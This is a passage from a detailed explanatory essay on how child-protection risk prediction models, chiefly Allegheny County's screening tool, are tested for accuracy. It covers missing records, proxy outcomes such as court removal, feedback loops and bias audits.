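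Another weakness of a random split is that the training and test cases come from the same years. A stricter test uses later cases. In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein fitted a model on children born in New Zealand in 2010 and scored those born in 2011.

Many published tests are less careful. *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Hall, Sage and colleagues, 2023) examined 15 studies from 2010 to 2020. Four did not report how they separated training cases from test cases, and one used the same cases for both. Studies that tried more algorithms tended to report better accuracy. Trying several algorithms is sensible, but when a researcher tries many and reports the best result, its higher accuracy is sometimes due to chance.

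### What the Allegheny tests found

Version 2's AUC of 0.76 covers all the children in the test. The model ranked Black children slightly less well than other children, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.77. For a screener, the high-risk flag matters more than the AUC. The developers' percentages imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 investigated reports, where "removal" means that a court removed at least one child named in the report within two years:

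| | Removal | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 113 | 125 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

Removal followed 48 percent of the flagged reports and 13 percent of the others, so the flag carries real information. It was still wrong slightly more often than it was right, and it missed almost half of the reports that ended in removal. (The developers' table puts the first figure at 47.6 percent, while their text says "around 43 percent".)

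The AUC can be fairly high despite so many wrong flags because it compares one report that led to removal with one that did not, as if the two groups were the same size. The tool flagged 54 percent of the reports that led to removal and 16 percent of those that did not. But the second group is almost four times as large, so more than half of the flagged reports did not lead to removal.

Removal rates differ more between the two ends of the scale. About 55 percent of reports with a score of 20 ended in removal. Version 2 recommended screening out reports that scored 10 or below if all the children were over 12. Only 4 percent of the test reports met both conditions, and 8 percent of those ended in removal.

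All these figures come from reports that staff had already chosen to investigate. Screeners also see reports that are not investigated, and removal is rarer among those. The developers checked version 1 on all reports, including those staff had screened out. The tool would have marked about a quarter of all reports for mandatory investigation, and the removal rate in that group was 22 percent, compared with 2 percent in the lowest-risk group. The check included cases the developers had used to fit the model, so the true difference may be smaller.

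The 48 percent figure describes families who had already seemed worrying enough to investigate, and the 22 percent figure mixes families who were investigated with families who were not, so neither is quite what a screener needs. A screener who has heard that "half of flagged reports end in removal" should expect a lower rate among the calls she takes.

### Hospital injuries and deaths

Removal is only a proxy for harm, so the Allegheny developers also compared the scores with injury records, which don't depend on the agency's decisions in the same way. The records came from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children.

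In the fullest version of this check, the developers linked hospital records to 47,305 reported children. They compared children in the top 5 percent of risk with those in the bottom half:

| Hospital visit for | Highest-risk 5 percent, per 100 children | Lowest-risk half, per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury linked to abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

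This is the best evidence that the score reflects more than the habits of caseworkers and judges. The link between scores and hospital visits also depended on the type of injury. In the earlier check on version 1, children with a score of 20 were 17 times as likely as those with a score of 1 to have a hospital visit for physical assault, but only 1.4 times as likely to have one for an accidental fall. If high-scoring families simply went to hospital more often, the two ratios should have been closer.

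In the same table, 98 of every 100 children in the highest-risk group had no hospital visit for an abuse-related injury. These children were not necessarily safe, because most abuse and neglect never leads to such a visit. But a high score does not predict that an individual child will be seriously injured.

The developers used cancer as a placebo, since a score for maltreatment risk shouldn't predict it. The score did not predict cancer in the study of 47,305 children. With version 2, however, the odds of a cancer visit among children who were not Black were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports, and the confidence interval excluded 1. The odds ratio for abusive injury in the same group was 1.60. Cancer visits are rare and this was one of several comparisons, so the cancer result may be due to chance. It could also mean that high-scoring children in this group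 were more likely to use this hospital or easier to match to its records, which would also explain part of the injury result. Among Black children, high-risk reports were not associated with cancer visits, and their association with abusive injury was weaker, with an odds ratio of 1.23.

However, the hospital data are not wholly independent of the agency. A doctor who knows that a family has a child-protection history may be more likely to record an injury as abuse. Doctors also report suspected abuse, so an injury can lead to the report that produces the score. Some of the checks included injuries that occurred before the report, but the version 2 ratios include only visits after it.

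Deaths are harder to study because there are so few. The county had scores for 123 cases in which a child died or nearly died from maltreatment, and 60 of them fell in version 1's mandatory group, which contained a quarter of all reports. But in most of these cases the incident came before the report or at about the same time, so this is weak evidence that the tool predicts such incidents. Only 18 scored reports came more than 50 days before the incident. Half of those scored 15 or higher, compared with about 30 percent of all records, but with 18 cases chance could explain the difference.

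For version 2, the developers estimated that each extra point on the score was associated with 0.074 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 records. If the effect is the same along the whole scale, the risk for a child who scores 20 is about 1.4 in 1,000 higher than for a child who scores 1. According to *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020), regression models in general tend to predict severe abuse poorly because they fit the typical case, and cases of severe abuse are statistical outliers.

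### Comparisons with questionnaires and simple rules

An agency choosing between a predictive model and a structured assessment tool would like to see both applied to the same children, but Allegheny's published comparison did not do this. The developers took results for California's Structured Decision Making risk tool from another team's study of 11,444 investigated families, then divided Allegheny's records into four groups of matching relative size.

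| Risk group | Share of cases | Removed, California questionnaire | Removed, Allegheny model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 25% | 2% | 2% |
| Moderate | about 45% | 4% | 6% |
| High | about 24% | 9% | 16% |
| Very high | 7% | 13% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 9% |

The developers concluded that children in the top group were 23 times as likely to be removed as those in the bottom group under their model, and nine times as likely under the questionnaire. Those ratios exaggerate the contrast because the bottom group's removal rate is only 2 percent, so a tiny change in it alters them a lot. The top group's removal rate was four times the average under the model in Allegheny and 2.6 times the average under the questionnaire in California. The model still does better on this measure, but the California study followed families for 18 months instead of two years, in a different state with different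 courts. The Allegheny figures also come from version 1, whose test had data leakage. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for a claim that the federal government now makes with confidence.

A second comparison applied the model and a set of one-line rules to the same Allegheny reports. One rule called a report high risk if anyone named in it had appeared in at least two reports during the past year. It flagged 21 percent of reports, and 15 percent of those were followed by a removal. When the model flagged the same number, 27 percent were followed by a removal. For another rule, which looked for a child under seven and at least one recent report, the corresponding figures were 14 percent for the rule and 31 percent for the model. The model therefore picks up information in the records that simple rules miss. However, a good questionnaire uses more information than these rules do, including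 the worker's own observations, which the county's databases lack.

Even fewer studies test models directly against human forecasters. The National Children's Advocacy Center's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026), an annotated bibliography, describes a study in which Wilkins and Bennett asked 581 social workers and ChatGPT to forecast what happened after 12 anonymised reports. ChatGPT did better than the average social worker on 11 of the 12, but the difference was not statistically significant, and 12 reports can't represent the range of cases an agency sees.

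### The English pilots

The most discouraging test of child-protection models was reported in *Machine Learning in Children's Services*, published in 2020 by What Works for Children's Social Care, a government-funded research centre in England. The researchers built models for four local authorities to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child's case would later escalate. They set the standard for success before they saw the results, so they could not adjust it afterwards to fit what the models achieved.

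The standard was an average precision of 65 percent. To calculate average precision, a researcher ranks the children from highest to lowest risk. For each child who had the outcome, she calculates the precision, also called positive predictive value, which is the share of children up to and including that child who had the outcome. She then averages those shares.

None of the models met the standard. On average, about six in ten children the models flagged did not go on to have the outcome, and the models missed about four in five of the children who did.

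Allegheny's model would almost certainly have failed the English researchers' test too, which required an average precision of 65 percent. Even at the model's highest score, only about 55 percent of reports were followed by removal, and the rate was lower at lower scores, so its average precision could hardly reach that level. The two teams reached opposite verdicts partly because Allegheny's developers wanted a model that ranked reports better than existing practice, while the English researchers wanted flags that were usually right. The English standard is closer to what a caseworker needs if she is going to act on a flag for one child.

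The English standard is also harder to meet for rarer outcomes. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the base rate, but its average precision is roughly equal to the base rate. For an outcome that happens to 5 percent of children, guessing gives an average precision of about 5 percent, far below the standard.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The English models may have done badly because local authorities hold thin, patchy records. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested prediction with much richer data in the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They used a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth, with repeated interviews and almost 13,000 variables per family. They gave 160 research teams the data up to age nine and half of the families' outcomes at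 age 15, and asked the teams to predict the other half.

The six outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, and a caregiver's layoff and job training. The organisers scored the entries with a version of R², which measures how much a model reduces the average squared error compared with predicting the mean for everyone. Perfect prediction scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple regression with four predictors that a sociologist had chosen.

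None of these outcomes was maltreatment or removal, so the results don't transfer directly. Still, R² values this low can describe the same performance as an AUC of 0.76. In the table of 1,000 Allegheny reports, a forecaster who knows only the base rate gives every report a 21 percent chance of removal. If she learns which reports have the flag, she can forecast 48 percent for those and 13 percent for the rest. That reduces her average squared error by about 13 percent, an R² of 0.13. The full score would do somewhat better than the flag alone. Allegheny's model therefore seems to be in the same range as the better results of the Challenge. It is useful for sorting thousands of reports but leaves most of the variation between families unexplained.

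*The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024) investigates the reasons for these prediction errors. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study that supplied the data, including some whose children had done much better or worse than the models predicted. They distinguished learning error, which occurs when researchers have too few cases or the model has the wrong form, from irreducible error. More data or a better method can reduce learning error. Irreducible error remains for anyone using the same data, because a decisive event may happen after the last interview or the survey may never have asked about something that mattered.

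Child-protection records cannot include events that happen after a prediction is made, and they also miss some existing circumstances. A model that scores a hotline call cannot account for a violent partner who moves in a month later. If a grandmother takes the children every weekend, that is unlikely to appear in any database. A larger sample would not solve either problem, although a caseworker might find out about the grandmother by asking.

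### The audit of a Danish algorithm

Outsiders have rarely been able to examine a child-protection model closely. One exception is a Danish tool, which a research team developed with the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring and based partly on the Allegheny example. According to a CPH Tech Policy Brief from the University of Copenhagen, the municipalities piloted it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained partial access to the model through freedom-of-information requests and audited it in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024).

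They found data leakage, so the developers' accuracy figures did not reliably show how accurate the model would be on new cases. They also found that the model produced inconsistent risk scores and gave too much weight to a child's age, which disadvantaged the youngest children. They "strongly advise against" using this kind of algorithm in child protection.

The finding about age is worrying because it may not show up in an overall accuracy figure. Suppose courts remove teenagers more often than toddlers, perhaps because teenagers' own behaviour brings them into care. A model can then get a good AUC largely by ranking teenagers above toddlers. It may be nearly useless for predicting which toddlers will be removed, and it will give low scores to the children least able to protect themselves or ask for help. Separate results for each age group would reveal this, as would altering only the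 age on a record and comparing the scores.

Auditing one flawed model is not enough to support the advice against all such models. But leakage also affected the first version of Allegheny's tool, where the developers found it themselves. With two cases among so few working tools, it is reasonable to distrust any accuracy figure that nobody outside the project has reproduced.

### Why accuracy differs between studies

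Published AUCs range from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. Several of the results below come from the review by Hall and colleagues. The larger Danish study is *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024), and the New York study is *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (Pac, Glied and colleagues, 2026).

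| Setting | Sample | Recorded outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| US foster care | 233,633 | No permanent legal home | 0.99 |
| Dutch medical records | 13,170 | Presumed maltreatment | 0.91 |
| New Zealand births | 121,482 | Substantiation by age two | 0.88 |
| Danish reports | 195,639 | Removal | above 0.87 |
| Allegheny, investigated reports | 13,577 tested | Removal within two years | 0.76 |
| Allegheny version 1, screened-out reports | 10,038 tested | New report within two years | 0.72 |
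| Japanese agency | 716 | Repeat substantiation within a year | 0.69 |
| New York Medicaid claims | 50,515 | Diagnosis code for abuse or neglect | 0.62 |

How well a model predicts depends on the outcome chosen, even within one county. Allegheny's developers predicted removal better than new reports, although they used the same databases. A new report depends on whether a neighbour or teacher happens to call, while removal follows a longer process that leaves more traces in a family's history. An outcome can also be too easy to predict, because a foster-care file that records a plan for the child's future may partly reveal how the case ended. An AUC of 0.99 is a reason to check whether the input data reveal the outcome in this way before trusting the result.

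A model's AUC also depends on which children it scores. If it scores every newborn in a country, millions of the comparisons are easy because most families have no sign of trouble in their records. Children who have been reported are already a selected group and resemble each other more, so they are harder to rank. A high AUC for a whole birth cohort is therefore weak evidence that the same method would rank a hotline's calls well.

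More detailed records seem to improve predictions. Rosholm and colleagues' model used extensive background information on each Danish child and family, and its AUC was much higher than that of Allegheny's model for a similar outcome among reported children. Denmark's national registers cover far more of people's lives than an American county's databases do. But the two countries also differ in who gets reported and why courts remove children, so the records may not explain the whole difference in AUC.

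In the New York study, by contrast, Pac and colleagues used only claims from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They also matched children with and without a maltreatment code on race, county, birthweight and benefit receipt, which stopped the model from using those characteristics and made prediction harder than it would be in practice.

The paper's headline result, a sensitivity of 98.5 percent and a specificity of 9.5 percent, can't be right. By design, 26.6 percent of the children had a maltreatment code, so those figures would make the model correct for only 33 percent of children. The paper reports an accuracy of 75 percent, which is what swapping the two figures gives. The paper almost certainly has the labels reversed, which means the model missed about nine in ten of the children with a code, the opposite of what the title claims. Calling every child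 safe would have been correct for 73 percent, nearly as accurate as the model. A hospital that relied on the published abstract might adopt the model expecting it to catch nearly every child with a code, when it would probably miss most of them.

A better-designed recent study, by Chor and colleagues in 2025, covered 12,621 young people in one Midwestern state's child-welfare system, according to a summary by the National Children's Advocacy Center. The researchers predicted who would need a programme to prevent foster placements from breaking down, and repeatedly retrained their models and tested them on later months. They judged the models on the 100 young people with the highest predicted need, because the programme could take roughly that many. The best model's positive predictive value was ten times the base rate. That is a large gain for a manager allocating places, but a caseworker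 would also need to know the base rate. If one young person in 100 needs the programme, nine in ten of those the model selects will not need it, even with a tenfold improvement.

Two recent reviews suggest that such care is unusual. *Prediction models for maltreatment risk* (Ahmed and Shaban, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found moderate to high accuracy in ranking, but little testing of calibration and few tests on outside populations. Bull and colleagues (2025) judged that all 11 studies they examined had a high or unclear risk of bias, and that only four reported enough for others to reproduce the model. The lack of calibration testing matters most to a caseworker, who needs a calibrated model to turn one child's score into a probability.

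### What past cases can't test

Even a flawless test on past cases can't show how screeners would respond to a score, because nobody saw one when those cases were decided. Allegheny's staff had already screened in three out of four of the highest-risk reports before the score existed, so the flag would have changed nothing for those. Its value depends on whether seeing it would lead screeners to change their minds about the right families in the remaining quarter.

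Past case records include only what happened to each child after the decisions that were made, so a model can predict those outcomes accurately without anyone learning whether a different decision would have been better for the child.

The agency may also have changed since the records were made. In late 2014, Pennsylvania widened its definitions of maltreatment and its list of people who must report it, and the number of reports rose. The developers found that the average score was lower in 2015 than in earlier years, and that the model predicting new reports had worked less well on reports from 2014, whose follow-up period extended past the rule change. The removal model showed no similar decline. Introducing a score also changes the records used to train the next model, because the score influences which families the agency investigates.

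## Audits of the records: what is missing and what stands in for harm

When researchers test a model on past cases, they take the agency's files as given. If a file omits an injury, the model can't use it, and if nobody records a later injury, the test counts the child as safe. Researchers who audit the records look for such gaps and examine how far the event a model predicts differs from the harm a caseworker wants to prevent.

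### What a child's file leaves out

Unreported harm is the hardest gap in the records to measure. A model that counts earlier reports counts zero both for a child who was safe and for one whose neighbours kept quiet. Even the worst cases can have no earlier report. Veale noted that Allegheny had received none in about 65 percent of its child deaths.

County records omit much of what happened to a family outside the county. The variables that Vaithianathan and colleagues list for version 2 of the Allegheny tool include months spent in the Allegheny County Jail. A father who served a sentence in Ohio has the same values on those variables as one who has never been to jail. The model also uses flags for whether the county had an identification number for a person before the report. These flags can mark someone as a newcomer but can't show what happened elsewhere.

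Other records are missing because the law requires their deletion. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county must delete an unfounded report after one year and 120 days, but can keep a founded one for five years and 120 days, or until the child turns 23. The rule protects families from old, unproven allegations. It also means a family's score can change from one month to the next even if nothing has changed at home.

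One person may have two identification numbers, and the county's matching software doesn't catch every duplicate, so a score can leave out everything stored under the second number. Some variables also originally drew on tables that staff complete only later, so the information wasn't there when a screener ran the score. The developers had built the model on finished records and couldn't reproduce how incomplete a file is in the middle of a call. The accuracy tests on past cases therefore used more complete data than the live tool sometimes had.

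In a survey soon after the launch, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. These figures are not an error rate, because a score that seems inaccurate can still be right.

Version 1 also did not use the caller's new allegation. The county reasoned that the model was better at estimating long-term risk and that the screener could weigh the new allegation herself. Version 2 added the allegation because screeners asked for it, but only as categories, such as substance abuse by a caregiver or an inadequate home. A report that a father drinks most evenings and a report that he passed out while bathing a baby could be entered into the model identically.

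In April 2017 about 10 percent of reports received no score, because the county had only basic details, such as age and address, for everyone named. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff investigated 23 percent of unscored reports, compared with 31 percent of low-scoring ones. Of the reports they investigated, they opened a case for 29 percent of the unscored ones and 35 percent of the low-scoring ones. Screeners presumably chose the most worrying unscored reports to investigate, so the 29 percent doesn't apply to all of them, but a lack of records is clearly poor evidence that a child is safe.

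### How a model treats a blank

A regression needs a number for every variable, so developers have to decide what to enter when a value is missing. In version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues entered zero and, for many groups of variables, added a flag that equals 1 if the information is missing.

If the county doesn't hold a child's birth record, the variable for whether her mother smoked before pregnancy is 0, as it would be for a non-smoker, and the flag for missing smoking information is 1. The developers estimated a weight for that flag from earlier children with the same gap, and the model adds it to the child's total. In effect, the model treats her as typical of children whose smoking information is missing, so the missing information raises her score if courts often removed those children and lowers it if they rarely did.

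This method is reasonable as long as information goes missing for the same reasons as before. If a software fault blanks the field for everyone, the old weight is no longer valid.

Flags also can't help with gaps that the developers can't detect. If a father was jailed in Ohio, for example, nothing in Allegheny's data shows that the record is missing. The data shows zero jail terms for him, so the model treats him as if he had never been jailed.

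### Two children in equal danger

Suppose Ana and Ben live in equally dangerous homes, and each has a mother being treated for depression. Ana's mother goes to a publicly funded clinic, and Medicaid paid for Ana's birth. Ben's mother has private insurance and sees a private therapist, who doesn't send records to the county. The two files are otherwise the same. Version 2 used variables like those below, but the weights shown are invented.

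| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Total from all other variables | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Mother on record as using behavioural health services | +0.4 | 0 |
| Medicaid paid for the birth | +0.3 | 0 |
| Private insurance paid for the birth | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Predicted chance of removal | 33% | 17% |

The last row comes from putting each total into the logistic formula. Ana's predicted chance of removal is about twice Ben's, although they are in equal danger.

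The model's arithmetic is correct. Ben's 17 percent is an average over children whose mothers have no depression and children whose mothers pay for treatment privately, because the county's data can't separate the two groups. The score can be well calibrated for both groups combined and still be too low for Ben. Ana's 33 percent might also accurately forecast removal, if courts more often remove children whose parents are known to public services. But a caseworker who compares the two scores would think Ana's home is more dangerous, when the county just has more information about her family.

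In real tools, the weight given to a record can raise or lower a family's score. The county said that under version 1, families who received public benefits had lower scores than similar families without them in 45 percent of cases. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2018) replied that benefits must then raise the score for the other 55 percent. That follows only if benefits changed every family's score, but the county's figure is consistent with scores rising for a large group. Version 2 dropped the benefits data. According to the Associated Press' *Here’s how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, the county has since removed birth records as well.

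### Recorded events in place of harm

The outcome data are incomplete too, because no agency has a full record of which children came to harm. Developers therefore train models to predict a recorded event as a proxy for harm, and each such event depends on somebody's decision.

| Recorded event | Who decides | Harm it misses | What else it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat report | Neighbours, relatives, teachers, police | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Custody disputes and repeated calls about one complaint |
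| Substantiation | An investigator | Harm without enough evidence, or never investigated | Mistaken findings |
| Removal | A judge, in a case the agency brings | Harm to children who stay at home | Children who would have been safe at home |

The county's first tool predicted two outcomes, repeat reports and removal, and the county defended both as fairly independent of its own staff. Repeat reports come from the community, and a judge decides on removal in a process where the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. The developers later dropped repeat reports, largely because of custody disputes and racial disproportion. That left removal, which depended more on the agency.

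That may have been a reasonable trade-off for a measure closer to serious harm. But a judge can only grant or refuse what the county requests, and never hears about a child whose case the county doesn't bring. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge "valid concerns" that a model trained on removal predicts how the system responds to a family instead of the underlying danger. Hospital records provide a partly independent check.

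Another reason they dropped repeat reports was that the high-scoring calls seemed less worth investigating to screening staff. Staff are more likely to use a score that makes sense to them. But if developers choose a target partly because it agrees with screeners' instincts, the score will be less useful for correcting those instincts where they are wrong.

### Outcomes that depend on an investigation

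Courts rarely remove a child unless someone has investigated the family, so the county learns whether a report would have led to removal only if it investigates. This is called the selective labels problem. Because of it, the developers fitted version 2 only on investigated reports, although the live tool also has to score reports that the county never investigates.

Suppose 100 reports have identical records. Screeners investigate the 40 in which the caller sounded most alarmed, and 12 of those end in removal. The model learns a rate of 30 percent. If screeners had also investigated the other 60, perhaps only six of those would have ended in removal, making the rate for all 100 reports 18 percent. The model still assigns 30 percent to the next report with the same record. The database doesn't contain the caller's alarm, so adding more records of the same kind wouldn't correct the estimate.

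### How past decisions affect later scores

Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports from each of two districts, North and South, and 100 children in each district are in danger. Staff investigate 600 reports from North and 300 from South, chosen at random, and courts remove half of the endangered children whom investigators visit. That produces 30 removals in North and 15 in South. A model trained on all the reports would predict that children in North are twice as likely to be removed. If the county then used those predictions to send even more investigators to North, the gap in removals would grow even though children in both districts were equally likely to be in danger.

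Allegheny avoided this simple version of the loop by training only on investigated reports. In the example, 30 out of 600 and 15 out of 300 are both 5 percent. But Version 2 also uses a family's earlier contact with the agency, counting past reports, founded allegations, case openings and foster placements. More investigations in North mean more families there have a case on file, and their children can score higher the next time someone calls. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) makes a similar argument about real agencies, that heavy surveillance and arbitrary decisions leave traces in the records and tools such as Allegheny's then build on them.

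Allegheny also keeps its scores from investigators. If they could see that a child had scored 20, they might look harder for grounds for removal, and the score would help produce the outcome it predicts. In 2019 the county considered letting investigation managers see the score. It named "reinforcing our own system behavior" as one risk, and as of 2024 it had not made the change, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

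These mechanisms are plausible, but knowing that a loop can exist doesn't tell anyone how much it has altered a particular child's score.

### Estimating what happens without an investigation

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) proposed a partial remedy in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. They argue that a screener needs to know what is likely to happen if nobody investigates. A model trained on all past reports doesn't estimate this, because some of the families in most danger received help. In their simulated data, 40 percent of cases would have gone badly without intervention, but only 17 percent actually did. An ordinary model would treat the cases where intervention prevented a bad outcome as low risk, and might recommend against helping similar families in future.

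Their counterfactual model learns only from reports that staff screened out. Testing it is harder, because it also has to work for the kinds of report that staff investigated. For those, nobody saw what would have happened otherwise. The researchers therefore estimate two things for every report: the risk of a bad outcome without an investigation, *s*, and the chance that staff would investigate, *π*. They combine these into

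$$s + \frac{1-T}{1-\pi}\,(Y-s)$$

where *T* is 1 if staff investigated the report and *Y* is 1 if the bad outcome followed. For an investigated report the second term disappears, leaving the estimate *s*. For a screened-out report, the real outcome corrects the estimate. If *π* was 75 percent, the correction counts four times, because this one screened-out report has to represent itself and three similar reports that staff investigated. The average over many reports will be close to the truth if either *s* or *π* is estimated well, so statisticians call the method "doubly robust".

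It rests on three assumptions:

- Investigating one family doesn't change what happens to another.
- The data include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and what would have happened without an investigation.
- Every report had some chance of being screened out.

Researchers can deal with the last assumption by excluding reports that staff were almost certain to investigate, but they can't test the second. Coston and colleagues consider it reasonable because their data included more than 1,000 features per call, including the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger. But those features record the call only as categories and ratings. If a caller's alarm affected the decision in ways the ratings didn't capture, and was also a sign of real danger, the estimates would be wrong.

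They applied the method to more than 30,000 Allegheny calls and predicted whether someone would report the family again within six months. If staff had investigated the highest-scoring half of reports, the counterfactual model would have identified 73 percent of those that actually led to foster placement. The ordinary model would have identified about 50 percent, no better than choosing half at random. When the models were used to rank investigated cases by likelihood of placement, the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62 and the ordinary one 0.48.

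This is strong evidence that ignoring the effect of past help can ruin a model. It doesn't show that the county's current tool fails, since that tool learns from investigated reports and predicts removal directly. The comparison also uses past placements as a sign of real danger, which is sound only if workers and courts mostly placed the right children.

The larger limitation is that the study's outcome was repeat reports, which Allegheny had abandoned as a poor proxy for serious harm. The researchers used them because their correction for selective labels needs an outcome that can occur without an investigation.

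### Washington's risk ratings and the workers' own notes

Some models use ratings that caseworkers enter on a form, and those ratings have problems of their own. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, studied the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, an assessment tool that more than 30 states have adopted. An investigator rates a list of risk factors from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk) and also describes the family in written case notes.

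Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 Washington cases from an earlier federally funded study, whose team had read the notes and coded them numerically. For physical abuse to the head, face or neck, for example, 1 meant no marks and 6 meant permanent disability or death. Saxena and colleagues found 11 factors that appeared in both the coded notes and the form, then counted two kinds of conflict. In one, the notes described at least moderate risk but the form was marked "no risk". In the other, the form had a rating of 3 or more but the notes explicitly described no risk.

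| Risk factor | Notes describe risk, form says none | Form shows risk, notes say none |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | not given |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0% | not given |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's poor emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Medical evidence of physical injury | 9.5% | not given |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

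The first column gives percentages of the cases in which the notes described the risk. So when a worker wrote that a home was unsafe, the form recorded no such risk almost a third of the time, and a model trained on the forms alone would treat those homes as safe.

Saxena and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure the form's accuracy, since one person wrote both accounts and either could be wrong. Some conflicts may not be mistakes. A worker might rate sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, and write in the notes that there is no continuing danger because the mother has protected the child. The worker may also have completed the two records at different times. Some of the disagreement may also come from how the earlier team turned prose into codes.

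The researchers also studied how workers arrive at an overall risk rating by building a regression that predicted it from the individual ratings. "Cooperation with agency" had the largest odds ratio, 1.52. Each extra point for poor cooperation multiplied the odds of a high overall rating by about one and a half, so moving from 0 to 5 would multiply them by about eight if the other ratings stayed the same. Poor cooperation was also closely associated with poor ratings for parenting skills, nurturance and protection of the child.

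Parents who refuse to deal with an investigator may be more dangerous, or a frustrated investigator may give them worse ratings on everything else. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because the same worker supplied both the individual ratings and the overall one. Either way, it shows what workers' judgements depend on, not what leads to harm. Saxena and colleagues point out that cooperation measures how parents respond to the agency, not whether the agency's help makes the child safer. A parent who fears losing a child may have good reasons to be guarded, and a model trained on such ratings would treat that guardedness as a risk factor.

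### The 2023 audit of the Allegheny tool

Allegheny's model uses the county's databases instead of a worker's questionnaire, but its developers still had to choose which data to include and how to display the result. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023) examines those choices. The county gave the researchers records very similar to its training data, the weights for several versions of the model, and three months of live data from early 2021. They mainly studied an updated version 2 and refitted it without certain variables to see what changed.

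Under one scoring rule, a household receives the score of its highest-scoring child. In one example, a caller reports concerns about a five-year-old who scores 5. The child's 10-year-old sibling scores 10, and the 15-year-old sibling scores 18. The screener sees a high-risk label that comes entirely from the 15-year-old's score.

The household rule also affected Black and other households differently. Black and other children received most individual scores at similar rates. Under the household rule, however, the tool would have labelled 33 percent of Black households as high risk, compared with 20 percent of others. The researchers, like the county, defined a Black household as one with at least one Black member. These households scored higher on average than other households of the same size, so size doesn't explain the gap.

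One can argue for using the highest score, because the county already assessed every child in a reported household before it had the tool, and danger to any of them is a reason to visit. But the label then describes the household, and a screener who applies it to one particular child could be badly wrong.

The researchers next examined behavioural health records, which can reveal a disability. They found real children whose records matched on everything the model used except one flag, which marks an alleged perpetrator who has ever used the county's behavioural health services. The children with the flag scored zero to three points higher. Three points can raise a score from 15 to 18, the threshold for the high-risk label. As in the example of Ana and Ben, a parent who used private treatment would probably not have the flag.

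This shows how the model uses the flag, but not whether the higher score predicted removal less accurately. To test that, the researchers used the refitted models. The model with all its variables had an AUC of 0.739. Without juvenile probation records, the AUC was 0.737, and dropping the behavioural health data also lowered it by less than 0.01.

Other variables record whether someone was "ever in" a system, such as the county jail or juvenile probation, however long ago. A parent cannot change them. In the 2010–2014 data, the jail flag applied to 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of others. Removing all the "ever in" variables again reduced the AUC only to 0.737.

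Leaving out these records lowered the AUC only slightly, so the county could have ranked children almost as well without them. This supports the argument that including them was a policy choice. But a small change in AUC can hide larger changes near the cut-off. The results also suggest that the remaining variables contain much of the same information. Among reports naming five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Dropping the "ever in" variables narrowed that gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

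HRDAG, a non-profit, worked on the audit with the ACLU. The title of its page about the work, *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), is more definite than the audit's measurements warrant. The ACLU states that its accuracy measures are not meant to settle whether the tool is fair. The audit also covers a model that the county has replaced, although the researchers believe several of the design choices survive in version 3, which again includes mental-health diagnoses.

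The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when it published. A county spokesman declined to answer the Associated Press' detailed questions about the critique. The county did defend its use of disability-related data, saying the data can be "predictive of the outcomes" and that children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect. The audit also cited a footnote in which the developers called one cut-off for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". They told the Associated Press that it referred to their early exploration of more than 800 features.

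The county's defence is incomplete because its data predict removal rather than harm. Traci LaLiberte, a specialist in disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that there is no evidence that parents with disabilities harm their children at higher rates. According to a 2012 federal report cited in the article, parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody in as many as 80 percent of cases. If courts remove children from disabled parents more readily, disability will predict removal whether or not it predicts harm. To answer the criticism, the county would need an outcome that doesn't depend on those decisions.

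### The same records without a score

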